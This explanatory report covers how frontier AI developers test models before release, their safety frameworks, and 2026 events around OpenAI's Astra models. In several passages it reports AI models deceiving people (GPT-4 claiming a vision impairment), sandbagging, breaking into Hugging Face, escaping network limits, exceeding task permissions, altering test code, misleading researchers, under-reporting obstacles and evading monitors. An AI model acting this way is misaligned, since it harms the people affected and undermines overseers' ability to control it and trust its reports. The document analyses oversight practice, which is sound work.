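# Testing Frontier AI Models Before Release, and the Case for Publishing the Results

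## What developers test before release, and how the practice began

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before releasing them to the public. They look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also look for misbehaviour by the model and weaknesses in the safeguards against both. Company leaders use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and the large developers then publish a report on the testing, called a system card or model card. The practice took shape between 2019 and 2024, mostly through voluntary steps, and the companies still do much of the testing themselves.

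A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The loose definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also requires a frontier model to differ from existing models in scale, design or mix of abilities. This novelty is part of the reason for testing, because researchers understand new kinds of model less well, and frontier models have shown abilities that their developers neither intended nor expected.

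Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. The company may put it in a product such as a chatbot, let other firms' software send it requests through an interface (an API), or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a company might need to test a model even before its own engineers use it as a coding assistant, because a capable model could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code it writes.

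### Three kinds of test and one judgement

A company might plan to sell a model as a programming assistant that customers will let read their code and run commands. The model's skill at finding security flaws can be used to exploit them as well as to repair them.

A capability test measures what the model can do when testers make every effort to get its best performance. To test hacking, they build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model good tools and careful instructions, remove whatever would make it refuse, and record how far into the network it gets. A conduct test measures what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack. The testers might give it an ordinary job, such as fixing a broken program, and restrict access to a file it needs. The model passes if it stops and asks, and fails if it hacks its way to the file, even if it fixes the program well.

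Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. Testers pose as criminals using the finished product. They ask for help with a break-in openly, then in disguise, then through a series of small, innocent-looking requests, and check whether the model refuses or the filters block them.

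These test scores don't by themselves show how risky a model is. To assess risk, the company also has to consider who might misuse the model, what those people could already do with existing tools, how well their likely targets can defend themselves, and how widely it plans to release the model. A model that gets deep into the practice network may be safe enough to release to a few vetted security firms but too dangerous to release to the public. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of large developers' practices by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes the same distinction. It separates evaluations, which are structured tests, from the analysis that follows, in which experts weigh the results against a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen.

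Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it misbehaved. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behavior. The capability result therefore determines how strong the evidence on safeguards and behavior must be. Weak filters matter little, for example, if the assistant cannot get past the first machine in the practice network.

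Authors classify these tests differently. Shevlane and colleagues divide them into tests for dangerous capabilities and tests for "alignment", in which they include a model's resistance to malicious users. The Frontier Model Forum's account covers only capabilities and leaves safeguards and alignment for separate treatment. However the tests are classified, confusing capabilities with safeguards does practical harm, because a model that declines to attack the practice network may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have been trained to refuse, and a determined user might find a way around that training.

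### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

The practice of publishing a written report with a model began with a concern about bias. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, responded to cases in which people had discovered a model's errors only after companies had put it to use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and a collaborator went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper proposed that each released model come with a one- or two-page document stating what the model was for, which uses were out of scope, and how it performed in tests on separate groups of people and combinations of groups. Its two worked examples were a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments.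 The proposal did not cover weapons or hacking, but it introduced the expectation that developers release a model together with its test results.

A month later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated coherent paragraphs of text, and declined to release all of it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the staged release that followed in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters (learned numbers), in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model of about 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions to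 four research institutions. One of them, a centre at the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists might exploit the model, and another, Cornell University, studied how readily people believed its output.

This added the idea that release could be gradual and could wait for evidence. The case also showed that a delay may not hold others back for long. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to demonstrate that it was possible, and OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once it had described the method and released a smaller version. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone attempting it, a result equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a danger that was slight from the start. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says the episode sparked debate, though some researchers continued to recommend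 staged release.

OpenAI delayed GPT-4's release for safety work and described that work in the *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023. The model had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to education, for red teaming, a security term for attacking a system to find its flaws. The card compares an early version that had minimal safeguards with the launched version, so readers can see some of what the safeguards changed. It is called a "system" card because it covers usage policies and monitoring for abuse as well as the model itself.

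The card also reported tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid shutdown without human help. In one exercise the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tried ineffective at the task as a whole. But it could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task, and it did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to repeat the work with fine-tuning and the final version to judge the launched model reliably. The card was a large advance in candour, but its finding on self-replication applied to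 a somewhat weaker model than the one the public received.

Two months later Shevlane and colleagues, including staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, turned such one-off exercises into a general procedure. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems. They proposed that developers study smaller models before a big training run, then test at intervals during the run, before release and afterwards. They also said that bad results should be grounds for delaying training or stopping a release, and that developers should report results to outsiders. Existing tests already covered bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The paper focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

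Governments then took up the idea. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published in July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. The promise covered only models more powerful than any the industry had already released. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second group of signatories that September, covers any model stronger than the signatory's own best, so it also applies to companies behind the leaders. Under the September text, companies should also publish their dangerous-capability tests "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", but each company decides what that extent is.

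The commitments made pre-release testing a public promise, but nobody was appointed to check it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on what they had disclosed by the end of that year. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of action, since most of the eight commitments did not require publication, but outsiders could not tell which.

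Reporting became mandatory under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. According to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), a law firm's summary, the administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report vital information, including red-team test results, to the Department of Commerce. This was the first time US developers had to share their results, though with the government and not the public. The requirement lasted about a year. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says it foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments survived the repeal.

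In May 2024, companies at the AI Seoul Summit signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which addressed what a company should do when a test goes badly. The White House text had set no rule for this. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set in advance the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

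### Why the developer tests first, and what is wrong with that

Before release, the developer is the only party that has the model. In the months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch, outsiders examined it only at OpenAI's invitation. The developer also holds the training records, which show what data went into the model and how its abilities grew, and the versions without safeguards that a proper capability test needs. Some tests can be run only inside the company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that for future models it could be important to run tests at checkpoints during training, when the model is still only on the company's own machines. Shevlane and colleagues want outside researchers and auditors as well, but they conclude that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because internal staff know the design and have deeper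 access than an API allows. ARC's experience with GPT-4 supports that conclusion.

The company that makes money by releasing a model also picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model and when to stop, interprets the scores, and writes the report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, that developers produce these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with testers under intense time pressure. They cite other industries whose own safety evidence misled the public: Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco companies' research, and Merck's data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx, which the company obscured for five years.

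Those companies concealed what they knew, but an AI developer can get a reassuring result without any deceit. If its testers make only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability, a model that has the ability will score as low as one that lacks it. Under a deadline, nobody at the company has a reason to question a low score.

According to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI worried that the launch might speed up a race between developers and erode safety standards, so it hired forecasters to estimate the effect of different launch plans. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce the danger. OpenAI launched in March instead. It may have had good reasons, and it deserves credit for publishing the forecast, but only OpenAI, which had a product to sell, weighed those reasons.

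Commercial interest can encourage testing as well as discourage it. A model that helps with an attack or deletes a customer's files damages the firm that sold it, and the signatories of the White House commitments accepted that thorough red teaming is essential to a successful product. This argument is strongest for harms that customers notice, and weaker for a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt people with no connection to the firm.

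Developers can reduce the conflict by separating the testers from the model's builders, as the Frontier Model Forum advises. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a testing group that reports directly to the company's leaders, which would make it independent of the product team but still part of the company. Outside testers have a related problem because they depend on the developer for early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the concern that auditors might seem at risk of losing that access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets it.

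### The position in late 2026

Large developers issue system cards with their major models, and *attaching requirements to model releases*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats both the cards and the testing behind them as established norms. The debate has largely shifted from whether developers should publish anything to how complete the cards are, how far anyone can check them, and how early they appear.

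The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, developers differed widely in how completely they reported results. Some gave numerical results alongside human scores, while one reported expert testing for weapons risks without any figures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticizes most companies for reporting results either with safeguards or without them, because readers need both to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or has safeguards that block it. Reports can also be hard to check. McCaslin and colleagues found that they often omit basic details of method and rely on private tests that nobody else can run.

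The disagreement over timing also covers the period before release. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that governments which learn of a model only when it is finished are forced to react late, and that outside testers can also prepare better if they know when training will end. In the United States, a 2026 executive order moves in this direction. According to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*, the government will ask for up to 30 days' access to certain models before their public release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline or if the review is too short to find the risks. The LessWrong essay objects to tying disclosure to the release date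 at all, because a card published on launch day can tell customers what they are getting but comes too late to inform anyone about the risks of internal deployment before that deployment begins.

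## From a feared harm to a release decision

Before a developer can use test scores to judge whether to release a model, it has to decide which harms it fears, how capable a model would have to be to cause them, and what it will do with a model that capable. The large developers set out these decisions in safety frameworks. The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company used in 2026 to rate its most capable models, the Astra line.

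### The chain from threat to decision

OpenAI starts from a threat model and tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the model to contribute to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone with the tools of about 2021 but no frontier model must be unable to cause it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. In the 2025 version of its framework, three dangers met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up AI research, possibly faster than people can oversee it.

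In the cyber threat model, practical bottlenecks limit how many serious attacks anyone can mount. An AI model that carried out attacks by itself could remove those bottlenecks and shift the advantage from defenders to attackers. OpenAI sets a threshold, called High, at the ability where this danger would begin. A model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

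Nobody can test that directly without attacking someone's network, so testers use substitutes, such as practice networks or software with known flaws. A high score overstates the danger if the substitutes are easier than real targets, and a low score understates it if the testers leave out a tool that real attackers would have. Staff then compare the results with the threshold, which has no pass mark and uses terms such as "reasonably hardened", so two careful people could interpret the same results differently.

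Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some risk always remains, because a few determined users may get past the filters, and the framework does not quantify how much is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control over a model.

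At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. Top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. At Google DeepMind, internal councils on safety and compliance decide. None of the three frameworks gives an outside body the power to veto a release.

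### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

One good demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder. A model may fail because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because it held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a method that overcomes sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Models used to fail even the easy parts of a task, which was the most convincing evidence of inability, but they now fall short by less. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests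 whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the result can't show the upper limit of Astra's ability.

Developers therefore often cannot show either. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, has reached the Critical level, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. The company came to this conclusion after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's other agentic work, including in training and testing.

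The argument for taking precautions before a model is proven dangerous is that waiting could allow harm the developer can't undo, while an unnecessary precaution subjects customers to some refusals and delays. Proof is also slow to gather. A study of whether novices do better laboratory work with a model's help can take months, and by then the developer may have a stronger model.

But precaution also hinders security researchers who would use the model for defence, and it makes ratings harder to interpret, because the public can't tell a model with a proven ability from one whose developer is unsure. OpenAI dealt with the second problem for Astra by continuing to test, and on 1 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it said the model did meet the Critical threshold.

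### What the three frameworks require

The table lists OpenAI's main thresholds alongside those in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and strong security |
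| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter to attackers | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
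| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt, as for cyber |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters against weapons requests, and security against theft of the model |
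| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help expert-backed teams to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | An assessment of the risk in a published report, with no automatic halt |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Give attackers enough help to add severe harm, or greatly accelerate or automate AI research | Security suited to the level, and a safety case that internal bodies approve before release |

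All three companies ask whether a model would help a weapon-maker, but they measure the help differently. OpenAI compares the model with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, so the comparison doesn't become easier to pass as earlier AI models spread. Google DeepMind asks how much additional harm to expect, which depends on the number of attackers and their resources as well as the model's skill. Its testers also set an alert level below each threshold, so the company has time to prepare before a model crosses the threshold.

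Only OpenAI's table includes an explicit halt at its highest level. The halt lasts until OpenAI itself has specified a sufficient standard of protection.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying development if the danger were serious and it held a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop when competitors are close behind. In the new version, it also separated the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

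Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their place at the front of safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone. Anthropic also argued that it could not say clearly, given the state of the science of testing, whether models had crossed some thresholds, and that a single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without help from governments.

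Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he saw the reasons for the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold with a promised pause had provided such a moment. A company's promise to slow down only when it has a comfortable lead is also weakest in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic can fairly reply that the new text is more honest, since a promise it did not expect to keep would have misled the public.

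Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has kept to this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants governments and companies to slow the leading developers together, so that none of them would lose its position by being cautious.

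### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's scaling policy had no formal threshold for hacking, and the company stated in the model's system card that the policy had not required the restriction. Its leaders based the decision on their own assessment of the danger.

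OpenAI did have a cyber threshold when Astra reached it that summer, and its framework required a halt. The company stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after agents running on its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It held back its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI could reasonably say that this met the framework's terms, since the company specified controls and stopped the work that did not meet them. But anyone who took "halt further development" to mean a complete stop would have expected more.

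To release Astra, OpenAI had to address two routes to harm. A criminal might use Astra to attack someone, or Astra might attack someone during ordinary work without being asked. On the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, so OpenAI added filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and limits on access.

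On the second, testers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but it comes from a simulation OpenAI designed around an incident it already knew about.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and began the release on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

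Models with the same Critical rating can be released to different groups of users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, with the same rating as Astra but only for vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Access to the two models differs because their safeguards differ. Astra's refusals and filters block much of the work that GPT-6 Cyber's customers need a model to do.

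### GPT-6.1 Astra and the turn to safety cases

OpenAI withheld its next planned Astra model because of how it behaved. According to Bloomberg (2026), the company said in late September that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within the scope and permissions of its tasks or at telling users what work it had done. None of OpenAI's tracked thresholds measures either quality. The framework requires a report on safeguards against misbehaviour for any model rated High or Critical, but it sets no minimum score. OpenAI's leaders made the judgement that this model fell short.

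In the same month, an OpenAI model that was still in training got past its network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's own account, reports that on 20 September the model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. This happened before anyone had decided whether to release the model, so a review held just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

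OpenAI responded by moving toward safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to industries where failures kill people. A safety case starts from a claim, such as that staff can use a model on company code without serious risk of sabotage. The writer divides it into smaller claims, such as that the model rarely attempts sabotage and that monitors would catch an attempt in time, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge a specific claim or its evidence. For instance, the claim about monitors is weak if they have never faced a model that was trying to evade them, even if they have passed many ordinary tests.

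When a model reaches a threshold, developers begin adding safeguards, and a safety case is meant to show that those safeguards are enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

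By November OpenAI had organised its controls around three stages, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, models train in isolated environments without live internet access, and the safety-case process calls for evidence about their behaviour throughout training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, the central system that enforces some of these controls. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Staff or a monitoring model can order a job to stop, and its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot run until it works again.

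Isolation matters less at the second stage, internal use, because staff want the model to read company code, search the web and use their messaging tools. According to IT之家, OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's training and on real-time monitoring for attempts to evade security or send data where it shouldn't go. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a limited internal trial in which a model built to work for long periods failed in ways that the tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

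The third stage is external release, where the company must also guard against misuse by very large numbers of strangers. A model can pass one review and fail the next because a permission that is harmless in a sealed research environment may cause harm on a customer's computer.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. It rated both Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical abilities. Astra was its first external release rated High for self-improvement.

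The cyber results supported caution. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved the evaluation's 15 hardest challenges. The Critical level therefore covers a wide range of ability, and OpenAI has no higher level to show how far a model has passed the threshold. The company tightened its default limits on cyber help and conceded that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

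The self-improvement rating was new, but it affected the release less than might be expected. In the 2025 framework, the only specific requirement at that level is strong security, because the main danger lies inside the company. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, describes a model that alters test code or misleads researchers about experiments. These errors might be mistaken for ordinary work and weaken the safety measures on later models. Before expanding internal use of the model, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research systems.

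The card also disclosed ways in which the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra. They were less resistant at first to attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. They were also more likely to leave out obstacles they had met when they reported on their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work, but the card's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 was than the withheld version. OpenAI may well have had good grounds for treating the two models differently, but nobody outside the company can check without a stated standard for honest reporting.

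thezvi gives the company credit for admitting the self-improvement rating and the regressions plainly. Mowshowitz also notes that the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, and he doubts that the added protections would hold in the cases that matter most. That is one critic's forecast, but the finding about evasion is OpenAI's own, and it bears directly on a safety case that relies on monitoring.

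### Whether a company can bind itself

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development and allow developers to update the policies as they learn more about the risks. Some provision for updates is necessary because nobody writing in 2023 could have foreseen every ability of a 2026 model, and a company stuck with a poor threshold would focus its effort on the wrong danger.

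But a company may want to revise a threshold just when it would constrain the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework on 18 August, eleven days after it said that Astra might be Critical. The company explained that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra by essentially the same wording as in the 2025 text and found that the model met it, so it did not avoid the rating by changing the definition. However, the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified a sufficient standard, so the company controlled how long the halt would last.

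OpenAI has also reserved a right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are better than a silent change, but the policy still lets the least careful developer influence the other developers' rules, which is the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause.

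Thresholds have nonetheless placed some burden on the companies that wrote them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had skipped that monitoring for the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do, so the incident may have prompted the change as much as the threshold did. Employees and critics can also hold a company to a written rule. Anthropic's change of policy drew criticism because the old promise had been clear enough for anyone to see that it was gone. A phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" is much harder to hold a company to, and the company can loosen its interpretation without changing the text.

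Outside enforcement could make it harder for companies to revise their frameworks, but it depends on what they write in them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state still has to work out how detailed the frameworks should be. An official can check whether a company ran a test by the date it promised, but will struggle to prove that a risk was not "sufficiently" small. Amodei proposes going further, with legal duties to assess risk, outside testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development, so that a company could not drop the main requirements by revising its own policy.

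## How tests of dangerous capabilities are run

A developer can't apply its safety framework to a model until testers report how capable the model is. Testers in biology, hacking and AI research use very different tasks but follow roughly the same procedure. They derive tasks from a threat model, choose a version of the AI model, draw out its best performance and score that performance. They then compare the score with a baseline and judge what it means for the harm they are worried about.

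### The common procedure

Testers measure a safe substitute for the real harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to do this. The one that takes the fewest resources is to run standard question sets and check that the new model scores below an older one already judged safe, which suits models that are clearly behind the leading ones. For a stronger model, testers ask specialists which obstacle stops most would-be attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes it. The approach that takes the most resources is a simulation, in which people or models work through a long stretch of the attack in harmless form. A simulation depends less on the specialists having named the right obstacle, which matters because a model that fails a test of one obstacle can still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

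The testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. Developers save snapshots, called checkpoints, during training. The Forum advises testing the version due for release or one very close to it, because nobody can yet reliably predict how abilities will change between checkpoints. Many testers also want a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the likely launch version and for a "railfree" version of it, which other testers call "helpful-only".

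The helpful-only version sometimes scores lower than the ordinary one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI used the higher figure.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. For a hacking test, the testers might give the model a command line, standard security tools and a way to keep notes, and let it work for a long time. They measure its work in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the elicitation effort to what a realistic attacker could manage, and leaving a margin for better techniques, which people often discover soon after a release.

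OpenAI runs its ordinary safety tests on GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way. It runs its capability tests at the highest setting and describes those results as an upper bound on capability, but in the Astra card it calls its capability results a lower bound. "Lower bound" is more accurate, because someone with better tools or more time might get the model to do more.

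Scoring rules can change a result as much as the model does, so the same score can mean quite different things on different tests. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw, awards full marks if any succeeds, and gives partial credit for progress. ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, gives no credit for partial progress. A second AI model checks that a successful attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

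Finally, the testers need a baseline, which may be the performance of experts, an earlier model, or people working without AI. A human baseline has to be fair. If the people in it have too little time, no reference works and no reason to try hard, almost any model will look impressive by comparison.

### Question sets and red-teaming in biology

OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers help given to novices, and the company suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of their main obstacles. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seldom write down. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on four sets of questions, most of them about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The company also uses the biology results as a guide to chemical risk, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones.

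| Question set | Expert baseline | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the sets, the baseline is the score that about 20% of the experts beat. For the tacit knowledge questions, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. The groups of experts were small. Twelve scientists provided the baseline for the unpublished methods, so that baseline depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

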